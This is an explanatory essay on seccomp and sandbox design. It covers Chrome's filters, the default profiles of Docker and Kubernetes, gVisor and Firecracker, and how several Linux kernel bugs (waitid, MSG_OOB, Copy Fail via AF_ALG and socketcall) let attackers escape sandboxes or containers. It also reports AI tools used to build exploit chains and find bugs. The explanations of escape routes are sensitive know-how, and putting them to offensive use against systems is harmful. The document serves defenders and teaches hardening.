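Those figures predate a sharp drop in the work needed to build a chain. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used AI agents to build one between 2 and 7 August 2026. The chain combined bugs in the JavaScript compiler, an image decoder and the crash reporter to run a program outside the sandbox on Windows. Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, a chain took a team of four about six to nine months. Google paid XBOW $250,000 and fixed all three bugs. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports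 that the agents used a publicly available model, so other people could attempt the same.

The Hacker News reports that in October an unreleased Anthropic model built five working exploit chains against several systems in laboratory tests (*Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows*, 2026). One of them escaped Chrome's sandbox (Ticong, *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms*, 2026). Because of the sandbox, XBOW still had to find and connect three bugs, but that requirement was a stronger deterrent when it took months of expert work. Defenders can use the same tools to find the bugs first, and they benefit from fixing even one bug in a chain.

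### What the separation costs

Each renderer needs memory for its own copy of the page engine's working data. Site isolation increases memory use because a page that embeds content from several sites may need several renderers. The extra Windows desktop adds about 4 MB, which is small compared with the memory the processes use.

Sandboxing makes more work for almost everyone who adds a feature. A new feature can open a file directly in a browser that runs as one process, but in Chrome its developers have to decide which process should do the work, define the messages between processes, and write checks that hold even if the sender is hostile. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* tells them that the browser process must be "maximally suspicious" of what it receives. A security reviewer then examines any change to the messages, usually along with the code on both sides.

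Developers cannot avoid the review by opening a private channel between a trusted website and the browser process. Chromium's *The browser process should not handle messages from web content* forbids such channels even for a company's own site, because the browser cannot verify who wrote the page.

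## Default filters for containers and the alternatives to a shared kernel

Chrome's developers could write a filter for each kind of process because they also wrote the processes. A container platform has to run whatever software its users bring, and it usually applies one filter to all of that software. The filter permits most system calls so that it doesn't break programs the platform's developers have never seen.

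### What makes up a container

A container starts from an *image*, a package that holds a program, its libraries and often most of a small Linux system, but no kernel. When a user starts an image, Docker restricts its processes in four ways:

1. Namespaces give them their own process numbers, file tree, network devices and host name.
2. *Control groups* limit their use of memory, processor time, disk and network, so that one container cannot starve the others.
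3. Docker withholds many capabilities, so a process that runs as administrator inside the container has only some of an administrator's powers.
4. A seccomp profile makes the kernel refuse certain system calls.

The container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, and the same kernel enforces all four restrictions. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) point out that Linux has no isolation within the kernel itself. A single kernel bug can therefore defeat all four, and new bugs of this kind turn up every year. Containers also share some of the kernel's data. The kernel keeps one copy of recently read files for the whole host, which is how the Copy Fail bug could let one container alter files that others were reading (Docker, 2026).

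### Docker's default profile

Formally, Docker's profile is an allowlist, because it returns an error for any call that no rule permits. In practice it resembles a list of exceptions. Docker gives a reason for each of the main calls it blocks, and most of them fall into a few groups:

| Reason for blocking | Examples |
|---|---|
| no namespace separates the resource | clock_settime, which sets the clock; keyctl, which manages stored keys |
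| the call affects the whole machine | reboot, init_module, swapon |
| the call can reveal information about the host | perf_event_open |
| attackers have used it to escape | io_uring_setup, open_by_handle_at |
| the call is obsolete | nfsservctl, uselib |

A reliable count of the blocked calls is hard to find. Docker's documentation gives "around 44" out of more than 300, but that figure dates back to at least February 2016. In 2020, Ghavamnia and colleagues counted 49 blocked and four partly blocked, out of 326. The current documentation lists 55 calls and describes the list as incomplete. For three of them (clone, personality and socket), the profile blocks only certain arguments. It blocks ptrace only on kernels older than 4.8, and Docker has allowed socketcall again since version 29.4.3. Excluding these five calls leaves 50, some of which do not exist on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.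 A training article, KodeKloud's *Implement Seccomp in Kubernetes*, puts the number at about 60.

The number of system calls that a default filter blocks depends on the processor, the kernel version and the container's privileges. For an ordinary container, 50 to 60 is a reasonable estimate, which leaves around 300 calls open.

The kernel would refuse many of the blocked calls anyway, because the container lacks the necessary capability. Filtering them still keeps the container from reaching the kernel code that runs before the capability check. The filter also blocks some operations that require no capability, such as creating a user namespace with unshare. An exploit for the kernel bug CVE-2022-0185 depended on unshare, which Docker's filter blocked, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6*.

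### How a rule works and how privileges change it

Docker stores the profile as a JSON file and converts it into a BPF filter when a container starts. This is a much shorter profile in the same format:

```
{ "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "syscalls": [
    { "names": ["read", "write", "openat"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW" },
    { "names": ["socket"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
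      "args": [{ "index": 0, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ", "value": 2 }] },
    { "names": ["open_by_handle_at"],
      "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
      "includes": { "caps": ["CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH"] } } ] }
```

The first line makes the file an allowlist by setting an error as the default result for any unlisted call. The first rule has no conditions. The second allows socket only if its first argument (index 0) is 2, the code for ordinary internet connections. Docker's rule for socket is much looser. It blocks only two types of socket, so it works as a small denylist inside the allowlist.

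The third rule permits open_by_handle_at, which opens a file by an internal identifier instead of a name. Docker includes this rule only if the user has given the container the CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH capability. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, used the same method to permit bpf to containers with CAP_BPF and perf_event_open to those with CAP_PERFMON. Other rules apply only to particular processor designs.

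In Docker 1.10, the default seccomp filter did not yet take into account which capabilities a container had. An administrator could grant a capability and find that the filter still blocked the system calls it was for, as the old warning in Docker's *Align default seccomp profile with selected capabilities* shows. The administrator then had to write a custom profile or turn the filter off, and turning it off was much less work. Linking the filter's rules to capabilities removed that reason to turn it off, but granting one broad capability can now allow several system calls at once.

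Docker's default profile refuses new kernel calls until its developers allow them. After reviewing the calls added in Linux 5.12 to 5.16, Docker's open-source project, Moby, allowed every container to use futex_waitv, which lets a thread wait for several events, but allowed mount_setattr, which changes the settings of mounted storage, only in containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Flatpak's denylist, by contrast, had let new mounting calls through.

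### What Kubernetes applies by default

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, applies no seccomp profile unless someone configures one. An image that runs behind Docker's filter on a developer's laptop may therefore run with no filter on the company's cluster. Without a filter, the exploit for CVE-2022-0185 could call unshare freely.

For each container or group of containers, a user can choose among three settings that Kubernetes describes in its reference for version 1.36:

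- `Unconfined` applies no filter.
- `RuntimeDefault` applies the default profile of the *container runtime*, the software on the node that actually starts containers.
- `Localhost` applies a profile from a file on the node.

A container marked as privileged always runs unconfined, whatever the user chooses.

Administrators can also make RuntimeDefault the default profile for a whole node. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021), the design document for this option, lists it as stable since version 1.27. The option is therefore available everywhere, but an administrator still has to turn it on. Auditors can use Tenable's *4.2.14 Ensure that the --seccomp-default parameter is set to true* to find nodes where it is off.

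Kubernetes leaves the filter off by default for backwards compatibility. Some existing workloads may need a call that the profile blocks, so an upgrade that turned the filter on could break them. When Kubernetes (2021) introduced the option to apply the filter by default, its developers acknowledged that leaving it off meant more workloads would run without seccomp, and they called for a long-term fix. They recommend testing the option first, then enabling it one node at a time. Runtimes also have different default profiles, so moving a container to another runtime can change which calls it may make. The developers considered a single Kubernetes profile to avoid this, but preferred not to ship and maintain another list.

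### Why a shared profile keeps growing

A profile for several programs has to permit every call that any of them needs. Consider the file-sending program, a web server and a tool that builds software, with their start-up calls left out:

| Program | Calls it needs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| all three | openat, read, write, close, exit_group | 5 |
| file sender | those five, socket, connect | 7 |
| web server | those five, socket, bind, listen, accept4 | 9 |
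| build tool | those five, clone, execve, waitid, unlink | 9 |

The shared list has 14 calls, twice as many as the file sender needs. It includes execve and waitid only because the build tool runs under the same profile, so an attacker who takes over the file sender can use execve to start another program or exploit a bug in waitid.

If program i needs the set of calls Aᵢ, the shared list for n programs is

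A = A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

A default container profile must allow every system call that at least one program needs, so adding a program can enlarge the set of allowed calls but never shrink it. Conditions on arguments loosen too, because the profile must accept any arguments that at least one program uses.

Rarely used calls therefore limit how strict the profile can be. Suppose each of n programs independently has a probability p of needing a certain call. The chance that none of them needs it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this chance is about 22% for 150 programs and less than 0.01% for 1,000. Real programs are not independent, since many use the same libraries, but a profile for the general public has to serve far more than 1,000 programs.

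The evidence fits this explanation. Ghavamnia and colleagues tested 150 images, and even the most demanding one did not need 100 of the system calls, twice as many as Docker's shared profile blocked. Developers can narrow the list of allowed calls by writing a profile for each image. Two other designs stop the container's programs from making system calls to the host at all, so one short filter can serve every workload.

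### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

Google's gVisor places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the *Sentry*, is an ordinary process written in Go that reimplements Linux's system calls, process table, memory management and network code. gVisor (2019) reported that the Sentry supported 237 of about 350 Linux calls. A program cannot use a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, because gVisor never passes a call through to the host.

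The file-sending program would run like this:

1. It calls openat for report.txt, and gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
2. The Sentry passes the request to the *Gofer*, a companion process with access to the container's files.
3. The Gofer opens the file, and the Sentry returns descriptor 3 from its own table.
4. When the program calls connect and write, the Sentry builds the network packets itself and sends them through a virtual network device.

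The Sentry's own seccomp filter blocks connect, but the program can still use connect normally because the Sentry implements it in its own code. Some calls need nothing from the host. For example, when the program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its table. Other calls lead the Sentry to make different host calls, such as futex, which it uses to wait for one of its own threads.

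Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, put the Sentry's allowlist at 53 host calls, or 68 when the container uses the host's network code for speed. In the standard arrangement described in gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry cannot create sockets on the host. It can open the container's files itself when the directfs setting is on; otherwise the Gofer opens them, as in the steps above. The filter can be the same for a database and a web server because it covers the host calls the Sentry needs rather than the calls the application makes.

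gVisor's default way of intercepting calls also uses seccomp. As Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, explains, a very restrictive filter makes each call from the program trigger a signal. A signal handler puts the request in memory shared with the Sentry, which carries it out. The host never resumes the original call, which rules out the race over file names that affected monitors like Janus.

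Signals are slow, so gVisor avoids most of them on Intel and AMD processors. A typical system call consists of two machine instructions totaling seven bytes. After the first signal, gVisor overwrites them with a seven-byte jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. The filter still catches any call that gVisor has not rewritten.

### Firecracker: a small virtual machine for each workload

A virtual machine gives each workload its own complete Linux kernel, the *guest kernel*. Software on the host, the *monitor*, provides the guest kernel with virtual devices. Traditional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory, and their monitors are large. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has 1.4 million lines of C, according to MIT's notes.

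Amazon wanted to run short jobs from many customers on the same hardware, so its engineers wrote a smaller virtual machine monitor. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes this monitor, which already handled trillions of requests a month for the cloud services Lambda and Fargate. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Its virtual machines, called *microVMs*, have only a few devices, including a network card and a disk.

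If the file-sending program calls openat in a microVM, the guest kernel handles the call as a normal Linux kernel would. It finds the file on its virtual disk and requests numbered blocks of data from the monitor. The monitor doesn't interpret file names, links or permissions, so this interface leaves far less room for mistakes than the host's file-system calls do.

The processor runs the guest's instructions directly, with help from KVM, the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines. The monitor is itself confined by a separate user ID, its own namespaces and root directory, and a seccomp filter that permits 36 host system calls. In its stricter mode, the filter also checks the calls' arguments.

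### What the stronger isolation costs

Anjali and colleagues compared the designs on the same ten-core server. All ran a calculation at about the same speed, because the program's instructions execute directly on the processor in each case. The differences appeared when a program needed an operating system. The last row below comes from Wang and Zheng's approximate 2026 figures and the others from the 2020 study, which took Docker's old count of blocked calls at face value:

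| | Linux container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host calls permitted, of 350 | all but 44 | 53 or 68 | 36 |
| Network round trip (146 µs without isolation) | 149 µs | 319 µs | 371 µs |
| Lines of host kernel code run (63,163 without isolation) | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Start-up time | 300 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |

Docker's own software takes up most of the time needed to start a container, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, so the slow start does not come from sharing a kernel. Lin (2026) reports in *Paper Notes* that Firecracker's memory overhead is about 3 MB per microVM.

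Firecracker matched the host's network throughput, while gVisor reached 0.8 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit link. gVisor reached 3 gigabits per second when it used the host's network code instead of its own. Its developers had made its own network code several times faster in the year before the test, so these 2020 figures are a poor guide to its current speed.

System calls take longer when gVisor intercepts them. In measurements at the payments company Ant, published by gVisor (2021), getting the process ID took 62 nanoseconds on plain Linux, 830 when gVisor intercepted the call with KVM, and 6,249 with the older method that Systrap has since replaced. The delay barely affects programs that mostly calculate, but it noticeably slows data stores that handle many small requests.

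The filter around the Sentry also adds overhead. In *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, Perot (2024) timed how long a code library took to compile with the real filter and with one that allowed every call. The real filter accounted for up to 3.4 seconds, about 3.6% of the run and 15% of gVisor's total overhead. These percentages imply that compiling took roughly a third longer in gVisor than without it. Perot then sped up the filter by checking the most frequent calls first, starting with futex, and by removing redundant instructions, which reduced it to less than a quarter of its original length.

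### What an attacker has to break

In the table, gVisor and Firecracker each ran more of the host's kernel code than the same work did without isolation, though much of the additional code consisted of extra branches in functions that ordinary programs also use. These counts don't show that either alternative has a larger attack surface, because Anjali and colleagues recorded the code that harmless tests ran, not the code an attacker could cause to run. An attacker in a container can try around 300 system calls directly. In gVisor or Firecracker, the attacker must first take over the Sentry or the monitor to make host calls of their choice, and then has only a few dozen available.

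An attacker can escape an ordinary container with one suitable bug in the host's kernel. Escaping gVisor takes a bug in the Sentry, gVisor's own kernel, and then another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry's filter leaves open. The gVisor project emphasises that the two kernels share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work in both. The Sentry is also written in Go, which rules out most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in Linux.

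In Firecracker, a Linux bug may give an attacker control of the guest kernel, but that kernel serves only one workload. To escape, the attacker has to exploit the monitor through its virtual devices and then defeat the monitor's own sandbox. A bug in KVM could let the attacker skip both steps, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. In the calculation test, Firecracker ran about 6,100 lines of KVM code for Intel and AMD processors, compared with 3,500 for gVisor in its KVM mode and almost none for a container. According to MIT's notes, however, escapes from virtual machines are discovered less than once a year.

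The choice often depends on the available hardware and software. Firecracker requires KVM, which many rented cloud machines do not offer because they are virtual machines themselves. gVisor's default mode runs on those machines without KVM, but some programs will fail because the Sentry does not implement a feature they need. gVisor can also return unused memory to the host more easily than a traditional virtual machine, which reserves its memory in advance.

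Neither design prevents misuse of a workload's legitimate access, such as access to a folder of private keys that the user has shared with it. gVisor's developers therefore advise cloud providers to run each customer's work in a separate sandbox.

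## Escapes through operations the sandbox permits

A kernel bug helps an attacker inside a sandbox only if a permitted operation runs the faulty code. Researchers found three such bugs between 2017 and 2026. Two were reachable from Chrome's sandbox because its filter permitted waitid, a system call that renderers hardly needed, and a socket flag that Chrome never used. The third was reachable from Docker containers because Docker's default profile permitted a whole type of socket that few programs need.

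### A missing check in waitid

When a process calls waitid to learn whether a child process has ended, it supplies an address in its own memory where the kernel should write the answer. The kernel has to check that the address belongs to the process and not to the kernel itself. Its usual function for writing to a process's memory includes this check, but a faster version omits it so that code writing several values in a row can check the address once at the start.

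In Linux 4.13, developers switched waitid to a faster method of writing to a process's memory without adding the check that the address was outside the kernel's memory. Salls's *Exploiting CVE-2017-5123 with full protections* describes how a process could then give waitid an address in the kernel's memory and make the kernel overwrite its own data there.

Chrome's filter, like many seccomp filters, let renderers call waitid, although they had little use for it because the same filter stopped them from creating child processes. The filter received the call number and the address. It could have refused kernel addresses, since they fall in a separate numerical range and a filter can compare numbers in registers. But that rule would have repeated a check the kernel was supposed to make, and nobody had a reason to write it before the bug was known.

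The ban on child processes weakened the attack, because without a child to report on, waitid failed and wrote only zeros. Salls found that zeros were enough to remove the filter, because the kernel records in its own memory which threads have one, and the bug could erase that record. This worked about half the time and crashed the kernel the other half. Once the filter was gone, the process could create children, which gave Salls more control over the values written and led to full control of the machine.

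Kernel developers fixed the bug by restoring the check, and this fix protected every sandbox that permitted waitid. Filtering the call's options would not have helped, because the fault was in the call's ordinary use.

### A flag that Chrome never used

Chrome's processes exchange messages through local sockets, so a renderer's filter has to permit sending and receiving on them. Both operations accept flags that change what they do. One flag, MSG_OOB, marks a single byte as "out of band", so the receiver can read it ahead of the rest of the data. In August 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, described a bug in this feature, CVE-2025-38236, and showed that an attacker who controlled a renderer could use it to take over the kernel.

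Chrome did not use MSG_OOB, and little other software did apart from Oracle's products. Linux has supported the flag on local sockets since version 5.15, released in 2021. From then until December 2024, any kernel built with local sockets also included this feature.

Chrome's filter received the flags with each call, because they reach the kernel in a register, but it did not examine them. A rule against MSG_OOB would have been short, but writing it would have required someone to notice that the kernel had started to accept the flag on local sockets.

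The bug came from a mid-2024 fix for a minor fault that could falsely signal to a receiver that the data had ended. The fix introduced two ways for the kernel to free an out-of-band message and later use the same memory as if the message were still there. Syzkaller, a program that tests the kernel with semi-random sequences of system calls, found one of them within about two months, using a sequence of six calls. The other took eight calls, and nobody found it until a Project Zero researcher read the code in June 2025.

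If a random tester had a 1% chance of choosing each call correctly, needing two extra calls would make it 10,000 times less likely to find the bug. Syzkaller does better because it builds on sequences that reached new code, but the case still shows how a bug in a little-used feature can survive heavy testing.

Chrome now stops renderers from sending messages with MSG_OOB. Project Zero lists three earlier cases in which Chrome permitted a call for an ordinary purpose and exposed an obscure feature with it:

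| Permitted call | Ordinary purpose | Feature that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| futex | make a thread wait for another | priority inheritance, which adjusts the priority of waiting threads |
| memfd_create | create a file that exists only in memory | very large memory pages, used mainly by databases and similar servers |
| pipe2 | pass data between threads or processes | notifications from the kernel's key storage |

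Attackers who controlled the renderer could reach a bug in priority inheritance, and the code for large pages has had several bugs. Project Zero has the impression that side features like these often contain more bugs than the main function of a system call. That is plausible, since fewer people use these features and report faults in them.

### A forbidden call that withheld nothing

Chrome's filter blocks getcpu, a system call that returns the number of the processor core a thread is running on. The Project Zero exploit got this number without a system call, and needed it because the kernel keeps some of its data separately for each core.

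Linux can keep a record in each thread's memory and update the core number there whenever the thread moves to another core. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, the kernel also places code in every process, and this code gets the number with a processor instruction. The C library tries both methods before the getcpu system call because they are faster. The confined compression library described earlier could read the clock in a similar way.

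Blocking getcpu removes a little kernel code from the attack surface, but it does not hide the core number. Anyone who wants to withhold information from a process has to identify every way the process can get it, including those that never enter the kernel.

### Copy Fail and the kernel's encryption sockets

Linux has its own encryption code, mainly for internal uses such as secure network links. Ordinary programs can also use this code through a socket type called AF_ALG, but few do. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* advises administrators to disable the affected module until they can install a fixed kernel, and says this should break "nothing measurable" on the vast majority of systems.

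On 29 April 2026, researchers at the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which lets an unprivileged process change four bytes at a time in the kernel's cached copy of any file it can read. If the file is a setuid program, an attacker can alter the cached copy to gain root privileges. The file on disk stays the same. Containers share the cache with the host, so the change also affects the host and any other container that uses the file.

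Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces the bug to three changes, each of which was reasonable on its own:

1. In 2011, Linux gained an encryption routine for secure network links that used its caller's output memory as scratch space. Only other kernel code called it.
2. In 2015, AF_ALG gained support for this kind of encryption. A program could now pass a file to the routine without copying it, so the encryption code worked directly on the kernel's cached version. The input and output were still in separate memory, and the scratch data went to the output.
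3. In 2017, developers tried to save time by using the same memory for both. Part of the cached file now counted as output, and the scratch data could overwrite it.

Unlike many attacks on the kernel, an attack using this bug does not depend on timing, and the same short script worked on all four Linux distributions the finders tested. The fix undid the 2017 change, which had brought no benefit according to the fix's commit message.

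Docker's default profile allowed any container to create an AF_ALG socket without special capabilities, because Docker had not listed AF_ALG among the sockets to block. The filter could have refused the call, since AF_ALG is passed as the number 38 in the first argument of socket, which arrives in a register where the filter can read it.

### How the finders used an AI tool

According to the finders, the discovery began with Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori who had studied AF_ALG in earlier work on kernel exploits. Lee realised that programs could pass cached files into the encryption code, and suspected that nobody had looked closely at what happened to them there.

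The team then ran Xint Code, an AI tool that searches source code for vulnerabilities, on the kernel's encryption directory. In a short prompt, they asked it to examine all code that programs could reach through system calls, and mentioned Lee's observation about cached files. The scan took about an hour. Its most serious finding was Copy Fail, and it also reported another bug that could give a user administrator rights.

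Xint Code calls the discovery "AI-assisted". The account also advertises the tool, and the hour excludes the time Lee spent learning where to look. Even so, the fault involved three pieces of code written over six years, and people had missed the combination for almost nine more years. An unused feature is a greater risk if a tool can search all the code behind it in an hour.

### Docker's first block and the programs it broke

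The finders reported the bug to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April. They say they withheld the exploit for a month so that distributions could prepare, and that the major updates were out when they published it. But Docker says most distributions had no fix ready on the day of disclosure. Ubuntu still had none by 27 May.

Docker's developers therefore tried to protect containers on unpatched kernels. On 1 May, they released version 29.4.2, whose seccomp profile refused socket when the first argument was 38. This left an older way to create a socket. On 32-bit Intel systems, programs traditionally performed all socket operations through a single system call, *socketcall*. Its first argument says which operation to perform, and its second is the address of an array that holds the actual arguments:

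| Call | What the filter receives | Where the socket type is |
|---|---|---|
| socket | type, variant, protocol | in a register |
| socketcall | operation number, address of an array | in the process's memory |

The filter can detect that a program is creating a socket through socketcall, but not the socket's type. 64-bit processes in a container can also use socketcall by entering the kernel through the older 32-bit instruction. An architecture check like the one in the small allowlist earlier would stop them, but Docker's profile has to permit 32-bit calls because some images contain 32-bit programs.

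Version 29.4.2 therefore blocked socketcall altogether. Linux had offered separate socket calls to 32-bit programs since version 4.3, and Docker's developers assumed that most current programs used them. But older versions of the standard C library relied on socketcall, and so did every 32-bit program written in Go. The change broke networking in many containers, including some running SteamCMD, a tool for installing game servers, or Wine, which runs Windows programs.

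Docker (2026) offered a replacement profile that permitted socketcall again, and warned that containers using it would remain vulnerable to the attack. A forum guide for game-server owners, *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, loosened the filter further by also permitting AF_ALG sockets, although only socketcall was needed to restore 32-bit networking.

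### Moving the check to where the kernel creates the socket

On 6 May, five days after the first attempt, Docker released version 29.4.3, which permitted socketcall again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, the Linux Security Modules that most large distributions use. These modules check the socket's type just before the kernel creates it, regardless of which system call the program used, so they can refuse AF_ALG and still let 32-bit programs create ordinary sockets.

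The seccomp rule stayed in place as a second barrier. The protection now depends on how the host is set up:

| Host | AF_ALG through socket | AF_ALG through socketcall |
|---|---|---|
| AppArmor active | seccomp and AppArmor refuse | AppArmor refuses |
| SELinux active and enabled in Docker | seccomp and SELinux refuse | SELinux refuses |
| neither | seccomp refuses | Docker does not block it |

Docker disables SELinux support by default, so the last row still applied to administrators who updated Docker on a system with SELinux but did not enable that support. Version 29.4.3 also fixed a fault that had kept Docker's AppArmor profile from updating until the machine restarted. Without that fix, the new rule would have had no effect on many running servers.

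The same gap affected AF_VSOCK, a socket type that Docker had been blocking for longer. AF_VSOCK lets virtual machines communicate with their host, and no Linux namespace isolates it, so a container could use it to reach the software that runs the virtual machines. Moby's *Revert "seccomp: block socket calls to AF_VSOCK in default profile"* records that the developers removed the block from version 20.10 because it caused problems for users, but kept it from version 23.0 on. The block covered only the `socket` call, so containers could still reach AF_VSOCK through `socketcall` until Docker closed that route with AppArmor and SELinux rules on 3 September 2026, four months after doing so for AF_ALG.

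### The list of socket types that Docker tried in 2017

Docker once had a rule that would have blocked AF_ALG sockets before anyone knew of the Copy Fail bug. Cormack (2016) argued in *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* that developers were less likely to have checked the code for obsolete socket types. The rule allowed only five types: local sockets, IPv4, IPv6, messages to and from the kernel, and raw network packets, which also need a capability. Van Stijn's *Merge pull request #29076* (2017) added the rule to Docker's code on 18 January 2017, the same year the last of the three kernel changes created Copy Fail.

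The rule was also meant to cover socketcall, but it compared the second argument, which is the memory address of the array, with the numbers of the five types (1, 2, 10, 16 and 17). After someone pointed this out, Cormack removed the whole list in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* and advised users who wanted the protection to block all 32-bit calls.

The removal was consistent, since an attacker could have bypassed the rule, but it also gave up a partial defence. A correct list on socket alone would have stopped attacks that used only the direct call, including the script that Theori published in 2026.

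In May 2026, researchers published another set of kernel bugs, called Dirty Frag. One was in the code for RxRPC, a network protocol that few systems use. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43500 kernel* (2026) describes it as a way for any local user to gain more privileges. On a security mailing list, Greg Dahlman described the socket system call as "just too tempting of an interface" and proposed a system-wide text file listing the socket types that a machine may use. The suggested list had the same five types as Docker's old rule, with exceptions such as Bluetooth on desktops.

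Shepherd (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, replied that seccomp could already block socket types, and gave an example rule that refused AF_ALG. The rule was a one-entry denylist and did not cover socketcall. Dahlman's proposal would permit only listed types, whichever system call a program used.

Docker returned to the idea on 16 November 2026 with version 29.10.0, which blocks obsolete socket types in both the seccomp and the AppArmor profile, according to Docker (2026). The AppArmor rules supply what was missing in 2017, at least on hosts that use AppArmor.

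### Permission by default inside a permitted call

Many calls on an allowlist have no restrictions on their arguments, so the filter permits every flag and type those calls accept.

Write F for the set of features that the kernel offers through one call. The filter's author can choose among three policies:

| Condition on the call | Features permitted | If a kernel update adds a feature |
|---|---|---|
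| none | F | permitted |
| denylist D | F without D | permitted |
| allowlist P | only those in both F and P | refused |

Chrome's rule for sending and receiving had no condition on flags, and Docker's rule for socket had a short denylist before November 2026. Both filters would have refused a new system call, but they allowed whatever kernel developers added to a call they already permitted. Before 2021, the kernel rejected MSG_OOB on local sockets. After the update to Linux 5.15, an unchanged filter permitted this new feature and all the code that implements it.

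If the flags are in a register, a filter can apply an allowlist to them with little effort. Each flag is one bit of a number. Let f be the number that the program passes, and P the sum of the permitted flags. The filter permits the call only if

f AND (NOT P) = 0,

which means that f contains no bit outside P. Suppose a program needs only MSG_DONTWAIT, with the value 64, and MSG_NOSIGNAL, with the value 16,384, so that P is 16,448. A call with f = 64 passes. A call that adds MSG_OOB, with the value 1, has f = 65. The result is then 1, and the filter refuses. It would also refuse any flag that a later kernel introduces.

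Such rules take more work to maintain because the developer has to find out which flags the program and its libraries use, and a library update that starts using another flag may break the program. The method also fails when the details are in memory, as with socketcall, or in a queue that the filter never receives, as with io_uring. In these cases, the developer has to block the call or put the check deeper in the kernel.

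A stricter condition on waitid's flags would have made no difference. The developer could only have considered whether a process that is not allowed to create children needs a call that waits for them.

### What the filters still prevented

These cases are a biased sample because researchers write about bugs that let them escape a sandbox and rarely about bugs that a filter blocked. Salls, who escaped from Chrome's sandbox, still considered its filter "normally fairly effective" because most Linux kernel vulnerabilities are in system calls it blocks. Researchers have also counted the known kernel bugs that tighter allowlists would block.

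Copy Fail itself is evidence for filtering, because once the bug was known, a rule on one system-call argument could protect a machine before its kernel had a fix. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, advised blocking AF_ALG sockets and said this effectively prevents exploitation on unpatched kernels, which is true only if the block also covers socketcall. On many systems, administrators could disable the faulty module instead, so Docker slightly exaggerates when it says that for several days its update was the only protection available without a new kernel.

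Filters also make the remaining bugs harder to exploit. In the attack through MSG_OOB, the researcher could not create new processes, raise the limit of 4,096 open files, or use either of the two usual tools for pausing the kernel at a chosen moment. The researcher found substitutes for all of these among the permitted calls, and the finished exploit used about a dozen kernel interfaces. Project Zero thinks a renderer needs only some of them. Blocking a call that has no bugs can therefore still hinder an attacker who would use it to exploit a bug elsewhere.

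This extra work stops some attackers and delays others, but it gives less protection against bugs in operations that almost every program needs. In July 2026, Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) described GhostLock, a kernel bug that had been in all major Linux distributions since 2011. Exploiting it required no special privilege or kernel setting, and the company's exploit escaped from a container in 97% of attempts. Google paid $92,337 for it. In September, The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported another escape, through a bug in the local socket code that was not yet fixed in Ubuntu 26.04. Local sockets were one of the five socket types that Docker permitted in 2017, and a container platform cannot block them without breaking much ordinary software.

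## Writing allowlists by hand or from recorded runs

Chrome's filter let renderers call waitid, though they had almost no use for it. Mistakes like this come from choosing which calls to allow, which is separate from enforcing the list. A developer can choose the calls by reading the program's code or by running the program and recording the calls it makes. Most people do both.

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers confine a 115-line C program. The program, a *watchdog*, checks every two seconds whether a port on a remote server is open, writes each result to a log, and renames the log once it exceeds 200 bytes. All seven developers had used seccomp before. They had an hour for the task and could use any documentation they liked, and each received about $250 for the 90-minute session.

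Six of them produced a working filter. All six chose an allowlist, and no two solutions were the same:

| Developer | Calls permitted | Lines of code added | Test runs | Notable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 19 | 9 | left out exit_group |
| P2 | 11 | 43 | 8 | checked arguments |
| P3 | 22 | 298 | 19 | added variants of calls for other systems |
| P4 | no working filter | 25 | none counted | started from a copied filter in raw BPF |
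| P5 | 26 | 57 | 20 | had ChatGPT write the filter; left out exit_group |
| P6 | 11 | 58 | 14 | matched calls to the code before permitting them |
| P7 | 27 | 45 | 30 | permitted every recorded call |

### Where the hand-written lists went wrong

Every working list contained the same nine calls, which the main loop uses to open, write and rename files, contact the server and sleep. P1 permitted only those nine. P1 and P5 both forgot exit_group, which the watchdog needs to exit after an error, such as failing to open its log. They had concentrated on the main loop, where that call never occurs.

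P1's list of nine calls also omits rt_sigreturn, which a Linux process uses to return from a signal handler. The watchdog's code has a handler for a signal that a user can send, so the first such signal would crash the program.

P5 and P7 made the opposite mistake. They ran the watchdog under strace, a tool that prints each system call a program makes, and permitted everything it printed. Their lists included 15 calls that the watchdog did not need, such as mmap, ioctl and execve. Many of these appear in the output because starting any program requires them. The developers installed their filters from inside the program, after it had started, so the filters did not need to permit those startup calls. Because the lists permitted execve, an attacker who took over the watchdog could have started other programs.

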